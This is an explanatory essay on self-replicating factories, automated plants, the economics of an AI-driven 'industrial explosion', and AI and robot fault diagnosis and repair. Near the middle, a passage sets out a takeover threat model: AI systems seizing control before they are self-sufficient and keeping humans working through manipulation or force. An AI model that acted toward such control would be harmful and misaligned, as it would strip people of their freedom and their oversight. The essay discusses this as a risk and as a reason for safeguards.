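5. Robots assemble the parts into machines. Mobile robots install the new machines and repair the old ones.

A roof of solar cells supplies the power, and a central computer schedules production and maintenance. If every factory copied itself once a year, there would be 512 in the tenth working year.

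The 90–96% closure often associated with the study comes from earlier work on space factories that made products rather than copies of themselves. The remaining 4–10% would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Each 100-ton copy would therefore need 4 to 10 tons of imports. That is manageable for one copy, but growing from 256 factories to 512 in the tenth year would take 1,000 to 2,600 tons, at least ten times the mass of the original seed. A system that cannot make a few percent of its own parts can grow only as fast as those parts are supplied.

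The team's own calculation concerned chemical elements. For each element, it worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of new factory:

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team put at 93%. Aluminum makes up 6.8% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If a factory were 20% aluminum, it would need about 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a factory with just 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms. The scarcest element sets the total, because the plant can extract the others from the same soil.

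| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler mix of the non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

With any of the three mixes, the factory could reach 90% closure by processing only 2 to 14 kilograms. The last tenth would require far more processing, and the team thought importing it might be more economical. The table also shows how much a designer can gain by avoiding rare elements. For example, the lunar factory would use aluminum wire insulated with spun basalt.

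A factory can have the right elements and still be unable to make the parts it needs. Silicon makes up a fifth of lunar soil, but turning it into computer chips takes a fabrication plant with hundreds of machines. The NASA team called its figures for the design's components crude estimates and offered the design as a proof of principle. NASA's next leaders did not fund the follow-up.

A later plan would begin with a space industry that can't make all its own parts. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) estimate that landing about 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years could be enough to start it. People on Earth would control the machines remotely at first, and the industry would make more of its own parts with each generation.

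### How far Fanuc gets

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on how finished its parts are when it gets them. The NASA team imagined a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It could "reproduce" easily, but the feat would mean little. The team therefore proposed four phases of development, each harder than the last:

| Phase | What people supply | What the robots must make |
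|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | A working copy of a robot, which must then make another copy |
| B | More kinds of finished part | Copies and other useful products |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | All of the above, plus the parts and the machines that make them |
| D | Ore and soil | All of the above, plus the metals and chemicals |

Fanuc's robots assemble other robots from parts supplied to them. This corresponds to Phase A and closes one step of production. Fanuc also machines many of the parts, but Phase C would require the robots to build the machine tools too, and Fanuc still uses workers for some of that work. It probably buys its chips and bearings, both on NASA's list of vitamin parts.

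Japan's industry ministry set a goal well beyond Phase A several years before Fanuc opened its first robot plant. Its study "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing" ran from 1973 to 1976. Freitas and Merkle report that the plan was for a factory that could make about 2,000 different parts around the clock with a crew of 10, in place of a conventional factory with about 750 workers. The factory would also be capable of "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction".

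If 10 people were the entire staff, the plan would have cut the workforce by almost 99%. If 10 had to be on duty at all times, the factory would have needed about 42 people working 40 hours a week, a 94% cut. Either cut would have been far larger than the 80% at Jaikumar's unnamed factory.

The ministry's ambitions seem to have shrunk quickly. *A Computer Aided Manufacturing System Applied to Batch Manufacturing* (Putnam, 1977) described the Japanese project as aiming for a factory that would diagnose itself only "to an extent". The study led to a seven-year program costing 12 billion yen (about $57 million), but the program was for flexible manufacturing systems like Mazak's, which still needed a day shift.

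### Why 99% automation still needs people

Simple arithmetic shows how much human work is left as machines take over more of it:

H = Q × h × (1 − a).

H is the number of human hours, Q is output, h is the number of service hours that each unit requires, and a is the share of those hours that machines provide. Suppose a company makes 100,000 robots a year and each takes 20 hours of setup, maintenance and repair work. At a = 0.90, people work 200,000 hours, or 100 full-time jobs. At a = 0.99, they work 20,000 hours, or 10 jobs. If output then rises tenfold, the work again fills 100 jobs. Only a = 1 removes the need for people however much the company produces.

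The formula understates how hard it is to cover the remaining work, because it treats hours as interchangeable. Ten jobs' worth of repairs might be spread over 50 sites. If the company keeps one person on duty at each site at all times, it needs about 210 people.

The remaining tasks are also the rarest. Suppose a plant has 1,000 kinds of fault, and the 100 most common account for 90% of repair hours. If machines take over those 100, people still have to know how to fix the other 900, but they get only a tenth as many hours of practice. Robots are also hard to train for these repairs because the faults occur so rarely.

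### The case for an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to push *a* to 1. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes what might follow. First, AI would direct human workers through phones or wearable devices, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots would replace the workers, and factories full of robots would make more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought expects closure to be achieved by a large set of factories that supply one another, and does not expect any single robot to copy itself.

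Forethought makes two estimates of how quickly the robots could double with today's physical technology. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so if all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and a fast-growing industry would have to build new factories. Allowing for this and for cheaper labor raises the estimate to about a year.

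Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. A car factory needs steel, a steel mill needs electricity and a power station needs machinery. Binder combines the tables with data on each industry's equipment to estimate how fast the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. Today there would not be enough workers for the extra factories, but Binder calculates that if machines did the work, output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

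The cost of the robots has little effect on this calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a more technical treatment of the same method, finds that even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the economy would double in just over two years. This result depends on full automation, and the paper calls a forecast of slow growth "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". The tables show how fast a fully closed economy could grow, but they are not evidence that robots can repair an etch chamber or fit a wiring harness.

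### Objections

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate on whether that last step is near. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

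Lee's main objection is the breadth of the supply chain. AI depends on mines, logging, fiber-optic cables on poles and thousands of other things, in places far apart. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. Lee thinks tens of millions of people might be needed. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would learn many of these jobs together, as language models learned to code, converse and write essays from the same broad training. But the robots could run the mine in Chile without people only if they could also handle problems that nobody had shown them.

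Lee also stresses tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra expects AI to have learned much of this knowledge on the job by then, because automating fab work is profitable. She expects it to work out the rest by experiment. YMTC survived after its American vendors left, which gives her view some support, though it still had its own engineers.

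Lee's point about repairs is weaker. He doubts that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be worth having. But if the robot works for 160 hours between breakdowns, and other robots need 16 hours to make and fit a new motor, repairs take up only a tenth of the fleet's time. The fleet fails to sustain itself only if repairs take as long as the work between them. So the robots can be less durable than people, as long as they can do the repairs.

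Economists raise a related objection about the last few percent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth rest on a "knife edge". In the simplest models, output is proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of capital. If α is exactly 1, growth can continue at the same rate forever. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually set in, though this can take a long time. After a thousandfold increase in capital, each unit would still produce 71% as much as before if α were 0.95, but only 6% as much if α were 0.6.

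Binder makes a similar reply in terms of tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This is the labor formula with a = 0.95. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, which is a guess, but growth would help because 20 times as many factories would have 20 times as many rare faults to learn from. The argument also assumes that the displaced workers have the right skills and live near the right machines, which seems optimistic given Lee's mine.

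The time needed to build is a more certain limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change from today's economy, which makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand. If the economy reinvested half its output and new capital took six months to become productive, energy output would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. These times are counted from when full automation is already possible, and the model assumes that investors redirect their money at once.

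Chip production could take longer to expand. A reader of Part 1 asked whether such a complex industry, with such long lead times, could double every year. The author replied that chip production was too small a share of the economy's capital to hold growth back, but conceded that a larger industry in the model might contain a hidden bottleneck. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* later added extra time for commissioning semiconductor plants. Chip production's small share of capital doesn't settle whether it would slow growth, since a fab can have all its machines and still need months of adjustment before it makes good chips.

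Before that timeline even starts, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million affordable, repairable robots. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years ago but are still not everywhere. A robot that can build other robots would probably spread faster because it would attract far more investment than a delivery robot, but it would also have to work in many more places than sidewalks.

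### If production no longer needs people

Workers can bargain because production stops without them. Binder extends this argument to citizens, saying that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". If machines filled both roles, rulers could ignore the public, as some governments with large oil revenues already do.

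People would lose much of this leverage well before a = 1. In the Japanese plan, the 10 remaining workers could have stopped the factory by walking out, much as 750 could before. Each of the 10 would have had more power than before, but an owner can pay off or replace 10 people more easily than 750. The other 740 would have had no leverage over the factory. If AI could direct unskilled workers through an earpiece, a possibility Cotra and Lee discuss, even the remaining workers would be easy to replace.

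Forethought warns that a country with a lead in robots could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might be better placed to build such an economy, even if a rival developed the AI first. Binder doubts that regulation could prevent such an economy for long, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbors.

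Binder does not think the loss of accountability is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. Binder sees the main constraints as political. The comparison with oil states partly supports this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that does not need its citizens' labor can still answer to them. It is therefore important to establish strong institutions and broad ownership of the machines before people lose their bargaining power.

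Some writers think the dependence on human labor protects people from AI. A post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI system, because people run the power grid and make the spare parts. Graphics processors last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them exists only in engineers' heads.

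In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra agrees that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they could survive without humans. But she thinks they might take control much earlier and keep people working for them by manipulation or force. Human rulers have always depended on the labor of the people they ruled. Humanity could therefore lose its freedom even if the need for technicians kept it from extinction, and Cotra argues that safeguards shouldn't wait until AI is self-sufficient.

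## What people still do across these plants, and whether new robots change it

How close machines are to maintaining one another depends partly on what people still do in today's most automated plants. The table compares the main cases.

| Plant | What ran unattended, and for how long | People | Work left to them | Where the repair skill was | When something broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc, Japan | Machining cells; up to 720 hours, by Fanuc's claim | About four per shift on one plant's floor; 4,842 in the parent company | Some inspection and assembly, programs, repairs | On site, near the machines' designers | The cell tried again, or an engineer got an alarm by phone |
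| Mazak, Minokamo, 1986 | Machine tools; nights and Sundays | About 300 | Clamping parts, preparing tools, programs, repairs | On site | The machine probably waited for the next shift |
| ABA-PGT, Connecticut, 2002 | 14 molding machines; overnight | Not reported | Collecting gears, finding the causes of stops | On site | The machine stood idle until morning |
| GM, Hamtramck | No unattended run reported | 3,377 hourly workers in 2001 | Assembly, picking parts, repairs | On site | Early on, lines stopped for hours |
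| Tesla Model 3, 2017–18 | No unattended run reported | Not reported for the line | Assembly, round-the-clock maintenance | With a subcontractor, then Tesla's engineers | Tesla rebuilt equipment and gave some jobs back to people |
| Xiaomi phones, Beijing | No unattended run reported | About 220 on one line | Loading, inspection, cleaning lenses, repairs | On site; Xiaomi designed most of the equipment | Technicians answered alarms |
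| Zeekr cars, Ningbo | Welding; no length reported | 1,700 or 2,500, with 100 in welding | Wiring, sanding, inspection, maintenance | On site | Not reported |
| Gas plants | Gas production; no length reported | At Linde, one remote operator per ten plants | Restarts, maintenance visits | In remote centers and with traveling technicians | An operator restarted the plant remotely, or somebody went there |
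| Chip factories | Wafer processing; about a night, by calculation | About 420 maintenance staff for 500 machines, by calculation | Opening, cleaning and requalifying machines | On site, with help from vendors | Wafers went to another machine until technicians fixed the first |
| Microsoft's underwater data center | 864 servers; two years | None inside | None | Not needed | Failed servers stayed off |

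### Which jobs remain

Some form of repair appears in every row except the last, where Microsoft chose to leave broken servers alone. Cleaning and inspection by eye also recur, even in plants full of cameras and robots. These jobs don't always need rare skills, but people keep doing them because the work varies a little each time or because a machine would cost more than their wages.

Technicians and engineers make up more of the remaining staff, because automation removes operating work faster than maintenance work. At Jaikumar's unnamed factory, the number of operators and handlers fell by 80%, while Linde's remote control of gas plants cut maintenance costs by only 9%. If a plant with 100 operators and 20 maintenance workers made cuts of those sizes, it would have 20 operators and 18 maintenance workers left, and maintenance would go from a sixth of the staff to almost half.

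Long unattended runs also depended on a narrow range of products, as at Fanuc and the gas plants. The mold makers in Michigan made a wider range and could run overnight only because a single job lasted so long. The share of time a machine needs a person depends on how long it can run after each setup. If an hour of setup allows 100 hours of cutting, the machine needs a person about 1% of the time. If it allows only two hours, the share rises to a third.

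### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, and automation also removes the everyday practice that prepared operators for them.

Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, but under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Someone who has only monitored an automatic system for years may perform like a beginner again. Diagnosis suffers too, because people remember knowledge better when they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills.

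People who are not running a process also know less about its current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer who gets an alarm at home at 2 a.m. has had no chance to do that. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. In a chip factory, for example, the software that corrects film thickness could mask a failing part until the software can no longer compensate.

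The most reliable systems may need the most training, because technicians get the least practice repairing them. Suppose a certain fault occurs 50 times a year in a plant where five technicians share the repairs, so each fixes it about ten times a year. If better equipment cuts the fault to twice a year, each technician fixes it only once every two and a half years on average.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants and aircraft, where someone may have to take over quickly. A lathe can usually stop instead, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Losing manual control skills therefore matters less in a machine shop than in a chemical plant, but losing diagnostic skill still matters because technicians have to work out what went wrong when they arrive in the morning.

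Later evidence mostly supports the argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies in three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained. Martin's impression of the operators at Air Liquide also fits the argument. But people can still get practice by debugging new equipment, as in some of MacDuffie and Krafcik's car plants, or by investigating breakdowns, as at ABA-PGT.

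Companies can also give operators practice. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for part of each shift, or training them on simulators. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so the training has to cover general problem-solving as well as set responses.

### Demand for technicians

*Positive-Sum Automation?* (Armstrong, 2022), a slide presentation on American manufacturing, lists the need for specific repair skills and reliance on outside staff among the obstacles to automation. It also gives figures from Burning Glass, a company that analyzed online job advertisements. In the last quarter of 2019, 14.6% of new jobs in maintenance and repair required digital skills, compared with 18.6% in production and 58.7% in business operations. These percentages are seven years old and measure the skills employers asked for, not how many technicians they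 needed.

The 354,000 robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025 give a rough idea of the country's demand for people to look after robots. At one person for every nine robots, as in Zeekr's welding shop, the new robots would need about 39,000 people. At one technician for every 50 robots, they would need about 7,000. Many of them will have replaced older robots, so the number of additional jobs is probably smaller at either ratio.

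Automation can raise pay for the workers who stay. Armstrong describes a factory that makes small batches of many products. It automated its machines, required more skill from its production workers and paid them at least $30 an hour. It tied bonuses to the total hours the automated cells spent machining, which gave workers a reason to shorten changeovers. In another of his examples, a robot meant to help a technician assemble scientific equipment went unused because it was hard to reprogram.

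### Can AI diagnose an unfamiliar fault?

Most of the plants in the table ran fixed programs, so a person had to handle any problem the programmers had not foreseen. AI systems in 2026 can reason about faults that nobody described to them in advance, so the older plants may be a poor guide to future ones.

The best repair results are for software. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) put faults into the navigation software of simulated robots and asked AI models to repair it. A repair counted as successful if the robot then passed hidden tests, including driving missions. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 98 of 100 tasks. But on 50 tasks with two faults each, only 17 of its 49 successful repairs removed both faults.

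In one example, a robot steered too weakly and had also lost a cap on its speed command. Opus corrected the steering but did not restore the cap, and the robot still passed every test. Such a fault is especially dangerous in an unattended plant, because a missing speed limit or safety stop may have no effect until something else goes wrong. The result slightly understates the model's ability, since the documentation did not give the correct values for 18 of the 32 faults it left. Dan had also asked for minimal fixes, and without that request Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 successful repairs.

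Diagnosis was much harder when the models could not see the code and had to rely on measurements, as they would with a mechanical fault. Opus named both faults on only 10 of the 50 tasks. In another test, four models saw the same measurements and named the cause on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also received a simulator's prediction of what each possible cause would produce, they got 89 to 94 right. They could match evidence to a cause but had trouble predicting the evidence each cause would leave.

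An accurate simulation of a factory's machines might therefore improve diagnosis more than a more capable model would, but few plants have one. Singh cites interviews with maintenance practitioners who said many projects were still pilots or covered narrow uses such as detecting anomalies.

Models do better on a simpler machine with more sensors. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested 12 language models on readings from a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. The best model's first guess was right 61% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. The most efficient model needed fewer than two guesses on average to find the fault, while random guessing without repeats would take five. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

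A wrong guess only used up a turn in this test, but on a real machine it could mean fitting the wrong part or causing more damage. The models took about twice as long to find a fault when their first answers varied from one attempt to the next. A plant could therefore ask a model for several diagnoses and call a technician if they disagree.

Rare faults remain a problem because software has few examples to learn from. *FaultDiffusion* (2025) explains that software trained only on normal operation can detect a fault but cannot tell what kind it is. To work around this, *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) applies what software has learned from a machine with many recorded faults to a machine with none. *S2S-FDD* (2026) turns sensor signals into text so a language model can interpret them using old maintenance records. Neither approach helps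 much with a fault that nobody has recorded on any similar machine.

### Taking worn machines apart

Engineers have automated diagnosis far more than physical repair. Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues (2025) pointed out this gap in *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system*, which was written in 2017. They also cited an estimate that maintenance makes up as much as 35% of a machine tool's lifetime cost.

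Worn machines no longer match their design files. A screw may have rusted in place, or a mechanic may have glued two parts together. *From CAD to POMDP* (Baumgärtner, Hansjosten and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that plans for this. It starts with the design file, estimates the probability that each part will move, and updates these estimates as it works.

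Suppose the robot can reach a motor's rotor through a large lid in two minutes or a small one in three. If there is a 50% chance that the large lid is stuck, trying it first takes three and a half minutes on average, because half the time the robot also has to open the small lid. The robot should start with the small lid in that case, and with the large lid if the chance of sticking is below a third.

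The robot removed the target part in all 30 handling trials, according to eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* (2026). It removed screws in 60% of attempts at first, and in all 30 attempts once it searched for the screw before engaging it. When the researchers gave it a motor with a stuck screw, it milled off the lid. That works well for recycling, but a repair would then need a new lid.

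A language model can also choose the steps. In *UNMAKE*, Das, Neilan and Koskinopoulou (2026) used one to direct two robot arms in taking apart a hard drive, a small desktop computer and a laptop. The model chose each action without a list of steps, either unscrewing, removing a part or turning the device over, and cameras checked the result. The robot completed 89.7% of the steps without physical help, compared with 58.1% for a fixed sequence on the same equipment.

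The fixed sequence was easy to beat because it carried on even when an earlier screw was still in place. Only 8 of the 30 trials with the language model completed every step, though some of the others could not count as complete because a part was missing from the start. The laptop trials are a fairer test because all the parts were present. The robot completed 81.7% of the steps in those trials, but none of the ten finished without help.

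Repairing a machine also means putting it back together. If disassembly and reassembly take 12 steps each, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete the whole job 79% of the time.

*A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (Ruhe, Harlacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot cell that works on a controller, a motor drive and an operator panel, all of which factories use. These devices have brittle plastic clips, rounded screw heads and circuit boards that bend if the arms pull unevenly. The cell can remove screws, open covers and lever clips apart, and its designers want it to expose a damaged component without dismantling the undamaged parts. They have shown that the system's parts work together but have not yet measured how often it succeeds.

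### Robots that service robots

In April 2026, *GEN-1*, from the AI company Generalist, reported the highest success rate for a robot servicing another machine, 99%. It also reported that a robot had serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row without intervention. The company's previous model succeeded 50% of the time, and a version that had not learned from other tasks first succeeded 2% of the time. A robot with a success rate of exactly 99% would have only a 13% chance of 200 successes in a row, so the company may have shown an unusually good run or the true rate may be higher.

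The task required only about an hour of robot data, but the underlying model had already learned from half a million hours of recordings, mainly of people wearing sensors during ordinary activities. In *Are 'dark factories' real?* (2026), a page from Azumuta, which sells work-instruction software, the Ghent University roboticist Andreas Verleysen says general-purpose robots could be more than 100 years away if current methods continue. One reason is that robots lack anything like the vast amount of internet data used to train language models. Recordings of people could supply some of that missing data, which weakens this common argument about robot training.

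New robots could also help with rare faults. Replacing a motor takes much the same movements whether its bearing seized or its winding burned out, so a robot can practice on healthy machines. The shortage of examples of rare faults hinders diagnosis more than the physical work. This practice would not prepare a robot for a motor rusted to its mounting, but engineers can stage some of that damage, as the Karlsruhe team did with its stuck screw.

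Generalist acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried fell short of 99% and that some uses need a higher rate than that. Repeatedly servicing the same kind of vacuum is closer to preventive maintenance than to an unexpected repair. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* surveyed robot abilities before GEN-1's release and found that most demonstrations did not show whether a robot could transfer its skill to new objects or places.

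Robots have also made progress in production work. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. IT Brief UK reports that a wheeled humanoid at Siemens moved 60 containers an hour, succeeding more than 90% of the time, which could still mean up to six failures an hour.

### Access, spare parts and safety

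A repair robot has to reach the fault as well as recognize it. Maintenance World (2026) presents access as the main advantage of humanoids, which can climb steps, crouch and reach around obstacles in places built for people. Reaching inside a machine is harder. Epoch AI found robots that could plug cables into the front of a computer, but none that had connected them inside a crowded case, where a robot would have little room and a poor view.

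A dexterous robot also needs the right spare part to make a repair. Suppose a plant contains 2,000 kinds of part, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. About 20 parts will fail, but nobody can predict which. If the plant stocks spares for half the kinds, about ten repairs a year will still have to wait for a delivery. A robot that can make the part would avoid that wait, but only if the plant has the material, the design and a suitable machine.

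Safety rules could become simpler in an empty plant. Technicians lock off the power before they enter a robot cell so that nobody can start it while they are inside, and a repair robot might not need that protection. Other rules, such as the gas industry's ban on automatic resets after an emergency shutdown, protect the equipment and the surroundings as well as people. That ban would be worth keeping if an AI system fixed one fault and missed another, as Opus often did.

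Repair robots can break down too. Računalniške novice, a Slovenian technology site, reports that when robots made by the American company Figure detect a fault, they leave the work area and another robot takes over. Production continues, but the faulty robot still needs repair. A Japanese company has developed an "ambulance" for repairing humanoids on the spot (James, 2026, *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs*). In space, where the need is greatest, Turyshev notes that servicing missions have not yet demonstrated the repair of a disabled maintenance robot.

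Two robots that could repair each other would greatly reduce the time a plant spends without a working repair robot. If a repair robot fails every 1,000 hours on average and takes a day to fix, a plant with one such robot is without it for about 205 hours a year. With two that fail independently, both would be out of action for only about five hours a year. But when both are down, someone has to repair at least one of them, and a software error could stop both at once.
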